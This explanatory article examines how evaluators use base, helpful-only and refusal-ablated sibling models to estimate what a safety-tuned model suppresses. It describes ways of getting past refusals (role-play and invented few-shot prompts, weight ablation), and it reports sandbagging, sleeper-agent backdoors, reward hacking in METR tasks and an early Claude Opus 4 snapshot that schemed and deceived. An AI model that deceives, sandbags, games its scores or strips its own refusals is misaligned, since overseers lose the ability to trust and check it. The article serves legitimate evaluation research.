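# Using a less-constrained sibling model to estimate behaviour that a safety-tuned model suppresses

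## Safety-tuned models, their siblings, and what is being estimated

Developers train a safety-tuned language model to refuse certain requests or answer them only in part. This training makes the model safer to release but harder to assess, because an evaluator trying to find out what it could say or do often gets only a refusal. Researchers therefore often test a closely related model that seldom refuses, and treat the result as an estimate for the safety-tuned model.

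In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied such a case. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the unfinished sentence "The percentage of [occupation] that have a substance abuse problem is:" for each of 939 occupations in a US Department of Labor database. It refused every time. They then gave the same prompts to the version of Gemma from before chat training, which they could prompt directly because it had not learned to refuse.

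Suppose the earlier version puts the figure for roofers at 12 per cent. The question here is whether the chat version would give the same figure if it gave one, not whether the figure is accurate. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't claim to have a ground truth for such figures. The two versions might agree. But chat training might have changed the figure, or the chat version might have no figure for roofers at all and make one up whenever a prompt gets past the refusal.

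In this example, the chat version is the *tuned model*, the safety-tuned model under study. The earlier version is a *sibling*, a less-constrained model that shares starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with the tuned model and stands in for it in the test. *Suppressed behaviour* is what the tuned model would say or do if its safety training did not hold it back.

Suppression varies by topic, even within one model. The same Gemma chat model refused none of the questions about an occupation's annual income, 10% of those about its share of women and 80% of those about its average IQ. Yi-6B-Chat, from 01.AI, refused only 26% of the substance-abuse questions. Suppression can also take forms other than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes training that replaces flat refusals with answers inside safety limits, made up of cautions, safer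 alternatives and whatever information the developer's policy allows. An evaluator who counts only refusals will miss this. Some refusals come from outside the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that a company can place a separate classifier in front of a model to return an automatic non-answer when it detects a harmful topic.

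### How a tuned model comes about

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then, in a shorter run, on long documents. The result is a *base model*, which does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.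 Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the next step. The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. This teaches the model the format of question and reply.

Preference training has people or other models compare two whole responses to the same prompt, then pushes the model towards the better one and away from the worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to reproduce these judgements, and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. Much early safety training took place at this stage. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and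 harmlessness in separate datasets, because the two aims often conflict.

The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

No stage in this list is called "safety training", which makes it hard to subtract. A developer can put refusals into the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs or the rewards. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) places safety interventions in pre-training itself, which would leave even the base model partly constrained. Ettinger and colleagues also mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the second phase of base training, to prepare the model for later stages. The term "base model" therefore refers to a stage of training, and does not guarantee that the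 model has seen no instruction data or is free of safety constraints.

### Which relatives can stand in

The base model is the easiest sibling to find, since many developers of open models publish it, but it also differs from the tuned model in the most ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that all descend from one base. The conversational model started from a version that had already learned to write out long reasoning, and was then trained on about 2.2 million more examples, then on 260,000 preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning. Comparing it with the base measures the combined effect of all these stages. Six other checkpoints were trained from the base with reinforcement learning alone, so comparing one of them with the base isolates the effect of a single kind of training.

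A *helpful-only model* is closer to the tuned model. It has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes the cleanest comparison: one model trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone, and another with feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two models then differ, as nearly as possible, only in the harmlessness data.

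Modern training pipelines often rule that arrangement out. Bowen and colleagues observe that a developer may train for several aims at once, including refusal, so no earlier version exists that follows instructions but does not refuse, and someone has to make one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI did this for its open model gpt-oss by adding a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Anthropic (2026) likewise tested helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6, from which it had removed safeguards and harmlessness training. A helpful-only model of the OpenAI kind has had more training than the safety-tuned model, and the extra round can have other effects on its behaviour.

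To make a *refusal-ablated model*, an engineer also starts from the finished tuned model but edits its weights instead of training it further. The engineer looks for an internal pattern that separates refused prompts from answered ones, then changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. This does not always work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) required that the pattern differ clearly between refusal and non-refusal, and that removing it leave answers to harmless instructions almost unchanged. No pattern met both conditions in the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, which has half a billion parameters. The edit did not yield a high-quality model for Llama 3.1 405B either.

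All three kinds of sibling require access to weights or a developer willing to share. Outsiders have no base version to compare when a company offers a model only through an online interface. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used open models because outsiders comparing closed models cannot separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the models. Most published evidence on siblings therefore concerns open models, and mostly small ones.

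### Activations and probes

Sibling models can be compared by their behaviour and by their internal processing. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an *activation*, and in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 entries.

Layers do not replace the vector; they add to it. Write r for a token's vector on entering a layer. The layer computes

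r′ = r + Attention(r), and then r″ = r′ + MLP(r′),

where the attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) processes each token's vector by itself. The running sum that passes up through the layers is the *residual stream*. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Anything that influences the output has to pass through these vectors, which is why researchers look there for information that a model does not express.

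A *probe* is a simple reader of activations. For a linear probe, one picks a layer, records the activation x for each of a set of labelled inputs, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score

w·x + b

is high for one class and low for the other. The product w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, draws out a consequence: the score registers only the part of x that lies along w. An activation can move a long way at right angles to w and the score will stay exactly where it was.

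Suppose a probe for harmful requests is tested on four harmful prompts, which score 2.1, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3, and five harmless ones, which score 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, −1.1 and −1.8. The harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt. The *AUC*, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, is therefore 17/20 = 0.85. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

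Using the probe as an alarm also requires a *threshold*, the score at or above which it flags an input. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts, a *true-positive rate* of 75%, and two of the five harmless ones, a *false-positive rate* of 40%. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers these rates to 50% and 0%. The AUC does not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, adding 1 to all nine scores would leave the AUC at 0.85, but it would raise the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0 to 60%.

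Probes also differ in where their labels come from, which affects what their scores mean. Tsatsos used the safe or unsafe label that each test prompt's writer had given it, so his probe estimates a property of the request. Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted a linear regression to a model's own numerical answers, so their probe estimates what a model would reply. A probe of the first kind can classify every request correctly without showing what the tuned model would do with a harmful one.

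### Three meanings of "suppressed behaviour"

"Suppressed behaviour" can mean a capability the model declines to use, information it declines to state, or a disposition that appears only in some conditions. Each requires different evidence.

For a capability, the true answer is the score that the tuned model's own weights reach when the model makes a full attempt at the task. Researchers can build cases in which they know that score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a password-locked model as one fine-tuned to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Running the model with the password reveals the hidden score. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses such models to check whether methods for drawing out capabilities succeed. It also notes that real models may hide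 capabilities for other reasons, that the construction covers only capabilities that some prompt could reach, and that results depend on how well the lock holds. An ordinary tuned model has no password, so an evaluator can only try to draw out its best performance, and each attempt gives a lower bound on the true score.

Information is different, because a model can use a fact without stating it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions whose answers always fitted a user of one gender, and trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave it questions with two options, where the right option depended on the user's gender but the question didn't reveal it. The trained model did far better than the original, which performed at or near chance. We therefore know the true answer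 both because the researchers planted it and because the model's other answers depend on it.

Nobody planted the figure for roofers, so the closest thing to a true answer is the number the tuned model gives when a prompt gets past its refusal, and that number depends on the prompt. Shrivastava and Holtzman used two methods. In one, they showed the model five invented occupations, including "Lunar Botanists", each with a randomly generated figure, and then asked the real question. In the other, they had the model play an amoral character. They acknowledge that language models give inconsistent answers under different prompts. I think "the answer the model is withholding" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the prompt used to elicit it.

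A gap between what a model encodes and what it states also does not prove that safety training caused the gap. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge without reference to refusal. Under its definition, a model has hidden knowledge when some function of its internal states ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In all three models tested, the internal ranking captured more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%. An evaluator who finds such a gap in a safety-tuned model therefore needs to know how large it was before safety training.

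Dispositions are the hardest of the three. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do with dangerous tools under pressure, and finds this largely independent of what they can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that models with similar capabilities can differ in propensities such as risk aversion, and that these differences predict how well they perform. "Sleeper agents" are an extreme case, models that researchers have built to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The true value for a disposition is the rate at which the tuned model shows the behaviour over a stated set of conditions. Observing that rate requires testing the tuned model itself many times under those conditions, and the conditions that matter may be ones that nobody thought to include.

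Estimating dispositions this way also raises a conceptual problem, because safety training is meant to change them. For capabilities and information, the question is what one set of weights would do under different prompts. But if safety training has made a model less inclined to deceive, the sibling's stronger inclination may belong only to the sibling. Anyone who treats it as the tuned model's hidden inclination has to argue that the old disposition survives there and could return.

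### Two routes from the sibling to the tuned model

In one approach, the evaluator runs the test on the sibling and takes its score, answer or rate as the estimate. This requires no access to the tuned model, but it assumes that the training that separates the two models changed whether the behaviour appears but not the behaviour itself.

Bowen and colleagues require that a model without mitigations be at least about as capable as the tuned model in areas where neither refuses, which ordinary benchmarks can test. Extending that result to areas where the tuned model does refuse is still an inference. Its main theoretical support is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Shrivastava and Holtzman take from Zhou and colleagues. This is the idea that a model learns its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly settles style. The strong form looks doubtful for current models.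 Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each post-training stage of their reasoning model, and they credit their preference data with extending its reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone could achieve. A base model's score may therefore underestimate the tuned model's capabilities, either because the base model lacks skills that the tuned model acquired later or because it rambles where the test expects an answer.

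The other route is to train a probe on the sibling's activations and apply it to the tuned model. The evaluator keeps w and b fixed, runs the tuned model on new inputs, and computes scores from its activations at the same layer. Such a *frozen probe* requires access to the internals of both models, and their activation vectors must have the same length. In the occupation example, the probe would learn from the base model's activations and figures, then predict a figure for roofers from the chat version's activations, without the chat version having to answer.

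This route depends on what Tsatsos calls the *preserved-representation assumption*, which is that the later model keeps the earlier one's internal representation of a property closely enough that a linear classifier fitted to the earlier model still separates the classes. Most of the activation can change, as long as the component along the classifier's weight vector w keeps the two classes apart.

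Predicting behaviour also requires assuming that the tuned model still uses what the probe reads in the same way the sibling did. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. According to its subtitle, post-training "changes how language models read out what they represent", which contradicts the assumption as a general rule. If that is right, a frozen probe could read the right content from the tuned model and still predict its answer wrongly.

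The usual reference for a frozen probe is an *own probe*, one trained on the tuned model itself. Anyone with the model's activations can train one when the labels describe the inputs, such as whether a request is safe or unsafe. But if the labels are the model's own answers and the model refuses to give them, the researcher has to break through the refusal first, and any effect this has on the answers will carry over to the own probe.

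## What behavioural tests on the sibling show

When an evaluator uses the sibling's test score as the estimate for the tuned model, the quality of that estimate depends on how well the test draws out the sibling's abilities and how closely those abilities match the tuned model's.

### How developers use helpful-only models

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes pre-release tests on several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with broad safety training, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on questions about weapons, others on cyber or autonomy tasks. Anthropic pooled the scores from all the snapshots and, for many dangerous capabilities, reported the highest.

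Taking the highest score across snapshots for each test is cautious, but the resulting set of scores no longer describes any single model. It also inflates the scores by chance. Suppose five snapshots would each average 60 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The best of five single runs, one per snapshot, would then average about 63.5. This bias is tolerable for a company checking whether a model stays below a danger threshold, because it errs on the safe side. It is more of a problem for someone who wants to know what the released model would score.

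Anthropic has continued to test helpful-only versions of its later models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the section on catastrophic risks includes results from the helpful-only version, while most other results come from the final model with its safeguards. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic chose the version according to whether refusals would interfere with the test. It used an earlier helpful-only version for experts' attempts to get help with weapons and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final model for tests on modelling and designing biological sequences, because that model didn't tend to refuse them. According to a footnote, Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

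A test of influence campaigns shows how much an evaluation can depend on the sibling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The model receives tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results on simulated social media platforms. It has to run a campaign over several weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit its activity. In one scenario it must depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it must inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level.

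The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two tasks, while the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 24.0 and 23.5. The fully trained models refused both tasks, so the test's only evidence about ability comes from the helpful-only siblings.

Those scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build trust with people and change their beliefs over time. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the model scored at or near the test's maximum and Claude simulated the targets. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 5, whose helpful-only version scored 23.5 and 26.0, remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation.

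Both of Anthropic's reservations concern the test, and they would apply even if the helpful-only version were exactly as skilled as the released model. Whether it is equally skilled is a separate question. The card describes the helpful-only version in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having "reduced harmlessness training", which may not mean the same thing. The version used in the biology tests also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

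### Two sources of error

Let M be the score that an evaluator measures on the sibling, S the score the sibling would reach if it made a full attempt under good conditions, and T the score the tuned model would reach if nothing suppressed its behaviour. The evaluator knows M and wants T. The error is

M − T = (M − S) + (S − T).

M − S is the *measurement error*, which arises when the test fails to register what the sibling can do. S − T is the *model difference*, which comes from all the differences between the two models other than the suppression.

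OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a score depends heavily on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. It cites a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that score was a lower bound. Refusals also lower scores, and OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. This advice matters for helpful-only models too, since some of them still refuse.

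Measurement error can also make a model seem more capable than it is. METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Reducing measurement error does not necessarily improve the estimate for the tuned model. Suppose the sibling's true ability (S) is 72 and the tuned model's (T) is 66, but a weak harness gives the sibling a measured score (M) of 60. The measurement error is −12 and the model difference is +6, so the estimate is 6 points too low. If the evaluator then builds a harness that measures the sibling's ability exactly, M rises to 72 and the estimate is 6 points too high, an error of the same size. Only a comparison of the two models on tasks that both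 attempt with full effort can measure the model difference.

### Why success rates on attempted tasks can mislead

An obvious way to compare the two models is by their success rates on the tasks they attempt. Suppose an evaluator gives both models 100 dangerous tasks. The tuned model attempts 10 and solves 6, while the helpful-only model attempts 98 and solves 70. Their success rates on attempted tasks are then 60% and about 71%.

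It is tempting to conclude that safety training cost the tuned model some skill, or that the extra training behind the helpful-only model added some. But the tuned model chose its ten tasks by refusing the other ninety, and those ten may be unusually hard or unusually easy. The evaluator should look at how the helpful-only model did on the same ten. Assuming it attempted all of them, the same totals fit very different situations:

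| Helpful-only model on the 10 shared tasks | Helpful-only model on its other 88 tasks | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 solved (60%) | 64 solved (73%) | Equal skill; the shared tasks are harder than the rest |
| 9 solved (90%) | 61 solved (69%) | The helpful-only model is more skilled on the shared tasks |
| 4 solved (40%) | 66 solved (75%) | The tuned model is more skilled on the shared tasks |

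In the last case, the helpful-only model's 70 solved tasks could underestimate what the tuned model can do, even though the helpful-only model's overall success rate looks better.

Ten tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for 6 successes out of 10 is about 31% to 83%, which includes 71%. The shared tasks also don't directly measure how the tuned model would do on the ninety it refused. Without any assumptions, it could solve anywhere from 6 to 96 tasks. The sibling's result narrows that range only to the extent that the two models' skills match on the refused tasks.

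An evaluator can collect more tasks that both models will attempt by writing harmless ones that require the same skills, but performance on these may not carry over to the dangerous versions. The evaluator can also use prompts that get past the tuned model's refusals. These test the tuned model itself on the dangerous tasks, but an awkward prompt may make it perform worse than it could.

### Multiplying compliance by accuracy

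Some evaluators combine willingness and skill in one number, the share of all tasks that a model solves. This is the share of tasks it complies with multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. In the example, it is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 for the tuned model and 0.98 × 0.714 = 0.70 for the helpful-only model.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses a product of this kind to estimate *effective dangerous capabilities*, a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The *safety gap* is how much that capacity rises when the safeguards are removed. For the two models above, it would be 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

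The product is exact in that example because both factors come from the same tasks, whereas the toolkit has to take them from different tasks. A direct measurement would need realistic high-risk questions with expert answers. The toolkit's developers know of no such benchmark and point out that publishing one could create a security risk.

The behavioural tests measure compliance on 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. A language model wrote the questions, and a second model judges whether each answer complies. The tests measure accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but touch on related knowledge. The toolkit checks which of the letters A, B, C and D is the tested model's most probable first token, so the model gets credit for a correct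 choice even if it would have refused in words.

The toolkit's developers call this product a limited estimator, and the limits are substantial. It uses accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions in place of accuracy on dangerous open-ended ones. Choosing the right option from four is usually easier than writing correct instructions, so the product may be too high. It may also be too low if a model can work out in a long answer what it cannot identify in a single token.

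Guessing also distorts the safety gap. A model with no knowledge of the subject will get about 25% of four-option questions right by chance. If removing its safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95%, the product of accuracy and compliance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2375. The toolkit would report a safety gap of 0.225 even though the model has no dangerous knowledge. Subtracting the score expected from guessing would remove most of this effect.

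The toolkit's main finding is that the gap grows with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This could happen even if larger models' safeguards are no weaker. If removing safeguards raises compliance by the same amount at every size and doesn't change accuracy, the gap is proportional to accuracy, so a more knowledgeable model has a larger gap. The larger gap is still the relevant warning for a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

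### Reporting results before and after mitigation

A model can score low because it knows little or because it refuses to share what it knows. A single number also doesn't distinguish these cases, which call for different precautions. Bowen and colleagues therefore argue that companies should report evaluations from both before and after mitigation (safety training, filters and other protections).

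The result before mitigation estimates what someone could do with unrestricted access. An attacker might get that access by stealing the weights, fine-tuning the model through the company's own service, or finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. The result after mitigation gives only a lower bound on the harm people could cause using the model as the company offers it, because nobody can try every attack.

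A model that has a dangerous capability but refuses reliably may be acceptable behind a company's interface, but its weights need protection and publishing them would be unsafe. A model that lacks the capability but refuses poorly may be safe to release today, but its safeguards need work before the company applies them to a stronger successor. A company that tested only the version without mitigations would miss the weak safeguards.

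Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025 and found few comparisons of models before and after safety mitigation. OpenAI had published both sets of results for o1, which Bowen and colleagues considered a good precedent. Google had reported only on the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Meta described some cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but did not make clear how often they refused, and it had not reported results after mitigation. Outside evaluators mostly tested finished models, perhaps because companies gave them no other versions.

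Practice has changed since then. For its influence-campaign test, Anthropic reports the helpful-only model's score and also notes that the fully trained model refused. Its outside testers may now receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. The old complaint about undefined terms still partly applies, though. In describing its biology tests for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the helpful-only version lapsed on "a small fraction" of tasks and gives no rate there.

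Bowen and colleagues illustrated their proposal with four then-current models: o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated dangerous knowledge by giving the finished models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the same proxy benchmark. The models almost never refused these questions. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

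OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered about 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and the others with 10–15%, or only about four to six of the 39 requests. If the safety limit were 60% accuracy, GPT-4o would have needed stronger safeguards before any deployment, while o1 might have been acceptable behind a restricted interface. If the limit were 80%, all four might have been acceptable. Bowen and colleagues presented these examples to illustrate the reasoning, not as verdicts on the models.

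This design tests the tuned model's own weights, so the evaluator does not have to infer its behaviour from another model's, as in a sibling test. However, the questions are different, so the evaluator must infer performance on one kind of task from performance on another. A tuned model may show its chemistry knowledge in a multiple-choice test and still be unable to guide someone through a synthesis.

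In a smaller experiment on the open Llama 3 family, Bowen and colleagues could check the sibling directly. They fine-tuned the models to be approximately helpful-only and found that refusals fell sharply while accuracy on the chemistry questions held up. The extra training therefore did little to change the models' ability to answer those questions, though longer tasks might have shown a difference.

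One objection to reporting both is that a company needs only one sound argument for safety. If the unrestricted model cannot cause serious harm, refusal rates don't matter, and if safeguards reliably hold, neither does underlying capability. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help companies prepare for future models and for the failure of present safeguards. Another objection is that building a helpful-only model purely for testing creates a target for theft. They acknowledge this risk and recommend strict access controls.

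### Siblings differ by more than refusal

The model difference would be zero if the sibling were simply the tuned model without refusal. None of the usual siblings meets that description.

Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models also refuse some harmful requests. An evaluator should therefore measure a base model's refusal rate before treating it as unconstrained.

Base models also need different prompts, because they continue a text instead of replying to it. Evaluators usually show them several solved examples or give them an unfinished sentence to complete, as Shrivastava and Holtzman did in prompts about occupations. If the tuned model receives the question in chat form, any difference in scores reflects both the models and the prompts. Running both models on both formats helps to separate these influences, though perhaps neither format suits both models well. Later training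 also changes the model's internal processing.

Helpful-only models accept ordinary requests, so this problem is smaller for them, but the quality of their work can differ. People who tested Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons reported over-optimistic plans, errors of scale, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed some of these faults in the released model too, but said they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the model difference S − T is negative for such work, and the red-team results somewhat understate what the released model could do if its refusals failed.

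Refusal-ablated models seem at first to avoid these problems, because the edit aims at refusal alone. The *Safety Gap Toolkit* experiments found that this edit preserved the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions better than fine-tuning did. Good answers to harmless questions do not rule out a change in disposition, however, and that is what Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, set out to measure. ("Abliteration" is a common name for refusal ablation.)

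Fafuła, an independent researcher, had models predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming weeks. Each model received the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate, then gave a direction, a time horizon, a confidence level between 0 and 1, and a sentence of doubt about its decision. Short-term share movements are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models reflects inclination more than skill.

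He compared tuned versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 with refusal-ablated versions of the same models. Each model made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five samples per company per week. The two tuned models never refused in their combined 10,800 decisions, so ablation had no refusals to remove, and any difference it made had to be a side effect.

Both edited models were more optimistic. The share of predictions that a stock would rise went up by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The edited Qwen model chose a one-week time horizon in about 55% of cases, compared with about 95% for the tuned model. The edited models followed the required format almost as reliably as the tuned ones, so a simple loss of competence does not explain these shifts.

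The optimism result is the strongest, since Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. The confidence result needs more caution, because the change in Gemma is tiny and he chose part of the analysis after his planned measure of low confidence turned out to be almost empty. The work is also a draft, tests only one kind of decision, and takes both edited models from a single publisher. It is enough to refute the idea that refusal ablation reliably changes nothing but refusal, though it does not establish that the edit makes models optimistic in general.

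A refusal-ablated model can therefore give the wrong rate for a disposition, even on questions that the tuned model answers freely. An evaluator can't apply one standard correction, because the side effect on confidence had a different sign in each model family. Instead, the evaluator can run both models on similar tasks that neither refuses and measure the difference there.

A sibling downloaded from a third party may appear to differ from the tuned model because of the software around it. In the same experiment, the edited Gemma model came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions in the initial run. Fafuła discarded that run and collected the data again with the correct template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways, and the cleaner experiment overturned its main finding.

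### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

An early snapshot can also stand in for a released model, without anyone having removed its safeguards. In the best-known case, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (released in 2025). The snapshot schemed and deceived so often in these tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, internally or publicly. Apollo did not evaluate the released version.

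Anthropic published Apollo's finding in its system card and said the released model would have given a more reassuring result on the same kind of evaluation. That may well be true, since safety training is meant to change dispositions such as deception. But for the same reason, we cannot infer the released model's rate of deception from Apollo's result, which describes only the snapshot. We would need further testing to learn how much had changed.

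A critic of the card argued that Anthropic's belief was weak evidence for that change. In the critic's reading, the company ran the same tests on successive snapshots, used the results to guide further training, and stopped when a snapshot passed enough tests. A model produced this way will pass those tests whatever else it does. It might have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests covered, or detected that it was being tested.

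An Anthropic employee disputed this picture. The employee said that most of the assessment was a search for inputs that made the model behave badly, rather than a fixed set of tests, and that the company had not trained hard against the results. The employee accepted that the same problem would eventually arise if a developer kept training until its best search found nothing. The employee also said that nobody had meant the assessment to prove safety, and that the case for releasing the model rested mainly on the limits of its capabilities.

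Even if both sides were right about the process, the released model's rate would still be unknown. The critic asked Anthropic to hold some tests back during training and run them only on the final model. The critic also asked for an outside evaluation of that model, like Apollo's evaluation of the snapshot. Repeating Apollo's scenarios on the final model would have given two rates under the same conditions and directly measured the difference that Anthropic could only predict.

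## What safety training keeps and changes inside a model

Running the same test on both models shows how far their behaviour differs, but not whether safety training replaced the computation behind a behaviour or only changed when that computation takes effect. If most of the sibling's computation survives in the tuned model, the sibling's test scores are better evidence of the behaviour the tuned model suppresses, and a probe trained on the sibling's activations is more likely to work on the tuned model.

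### The idea that fine-tuning reuses what is there

By 2024, some evidence suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses computation built during pre-training. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) cite Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms a model already has, and Jain and colleagues (2024), who found that instruction tuning changes the weights very little.

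The second finding is weaker support than it looks, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. For example, refusal ablation makes a small change that removes one internal pattern, and this can stop most of a model's refusals.

For safety training, the reuse view requires that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families. Their test examples came in pairs that shared nearly all their words, such as a request about printing passable banknotes and one about printing stage money. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, with a million labelled examples, the probe's error (1 minus its AUC) fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. Error also fell with model size on the harmful requests and the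 four other tasks. The information is therefore available before any chat training, at least to a probe with many labels, although a base model may make little use of it.

### Sparse autoencoders

An activation has thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The common "TopK" version computes

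z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step gives every dictionary entry a strength, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The second step multiplies each entry's vector by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to bring the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Researchers call the dictionary entries *features*. Because only a few can be active at once, they tend to specialise, for example in Python code or mathematical expressions.

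Researchers can test whether a chat model reuses its base model's vectors by training a dictionary on the base model's activations and applying it to the chat model's. If the dictionary still reconstructs the activations well, the chat model's activations consist largely of the same vectors.

A 2024 experiment used a dictionary trained on the base model to reconstruct the chat model's activations at a middle layer of Mistral-7B. The researchers replaced the original activations with these reconstructions and measured how well the chat model still predicted ordinary text. Its prediction loss was 1.70 with the original activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. The base model's dictionary recovered 98.85% of that difference, which corresponds to a loss of about 1.80. A dictionary trained on the chat model itself recovered 99.01%, or a loss of about 1.79.

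The result is less conclusive than the percentages suggest. Setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The test used general web text, which rarely contains refusals, so a dictionary could miss everything related to refusal and still score almost as well. The researchers also had to exclude activations with extreme lengths, under 1% of the total, because neither dictionary could reconstruct the other model's.

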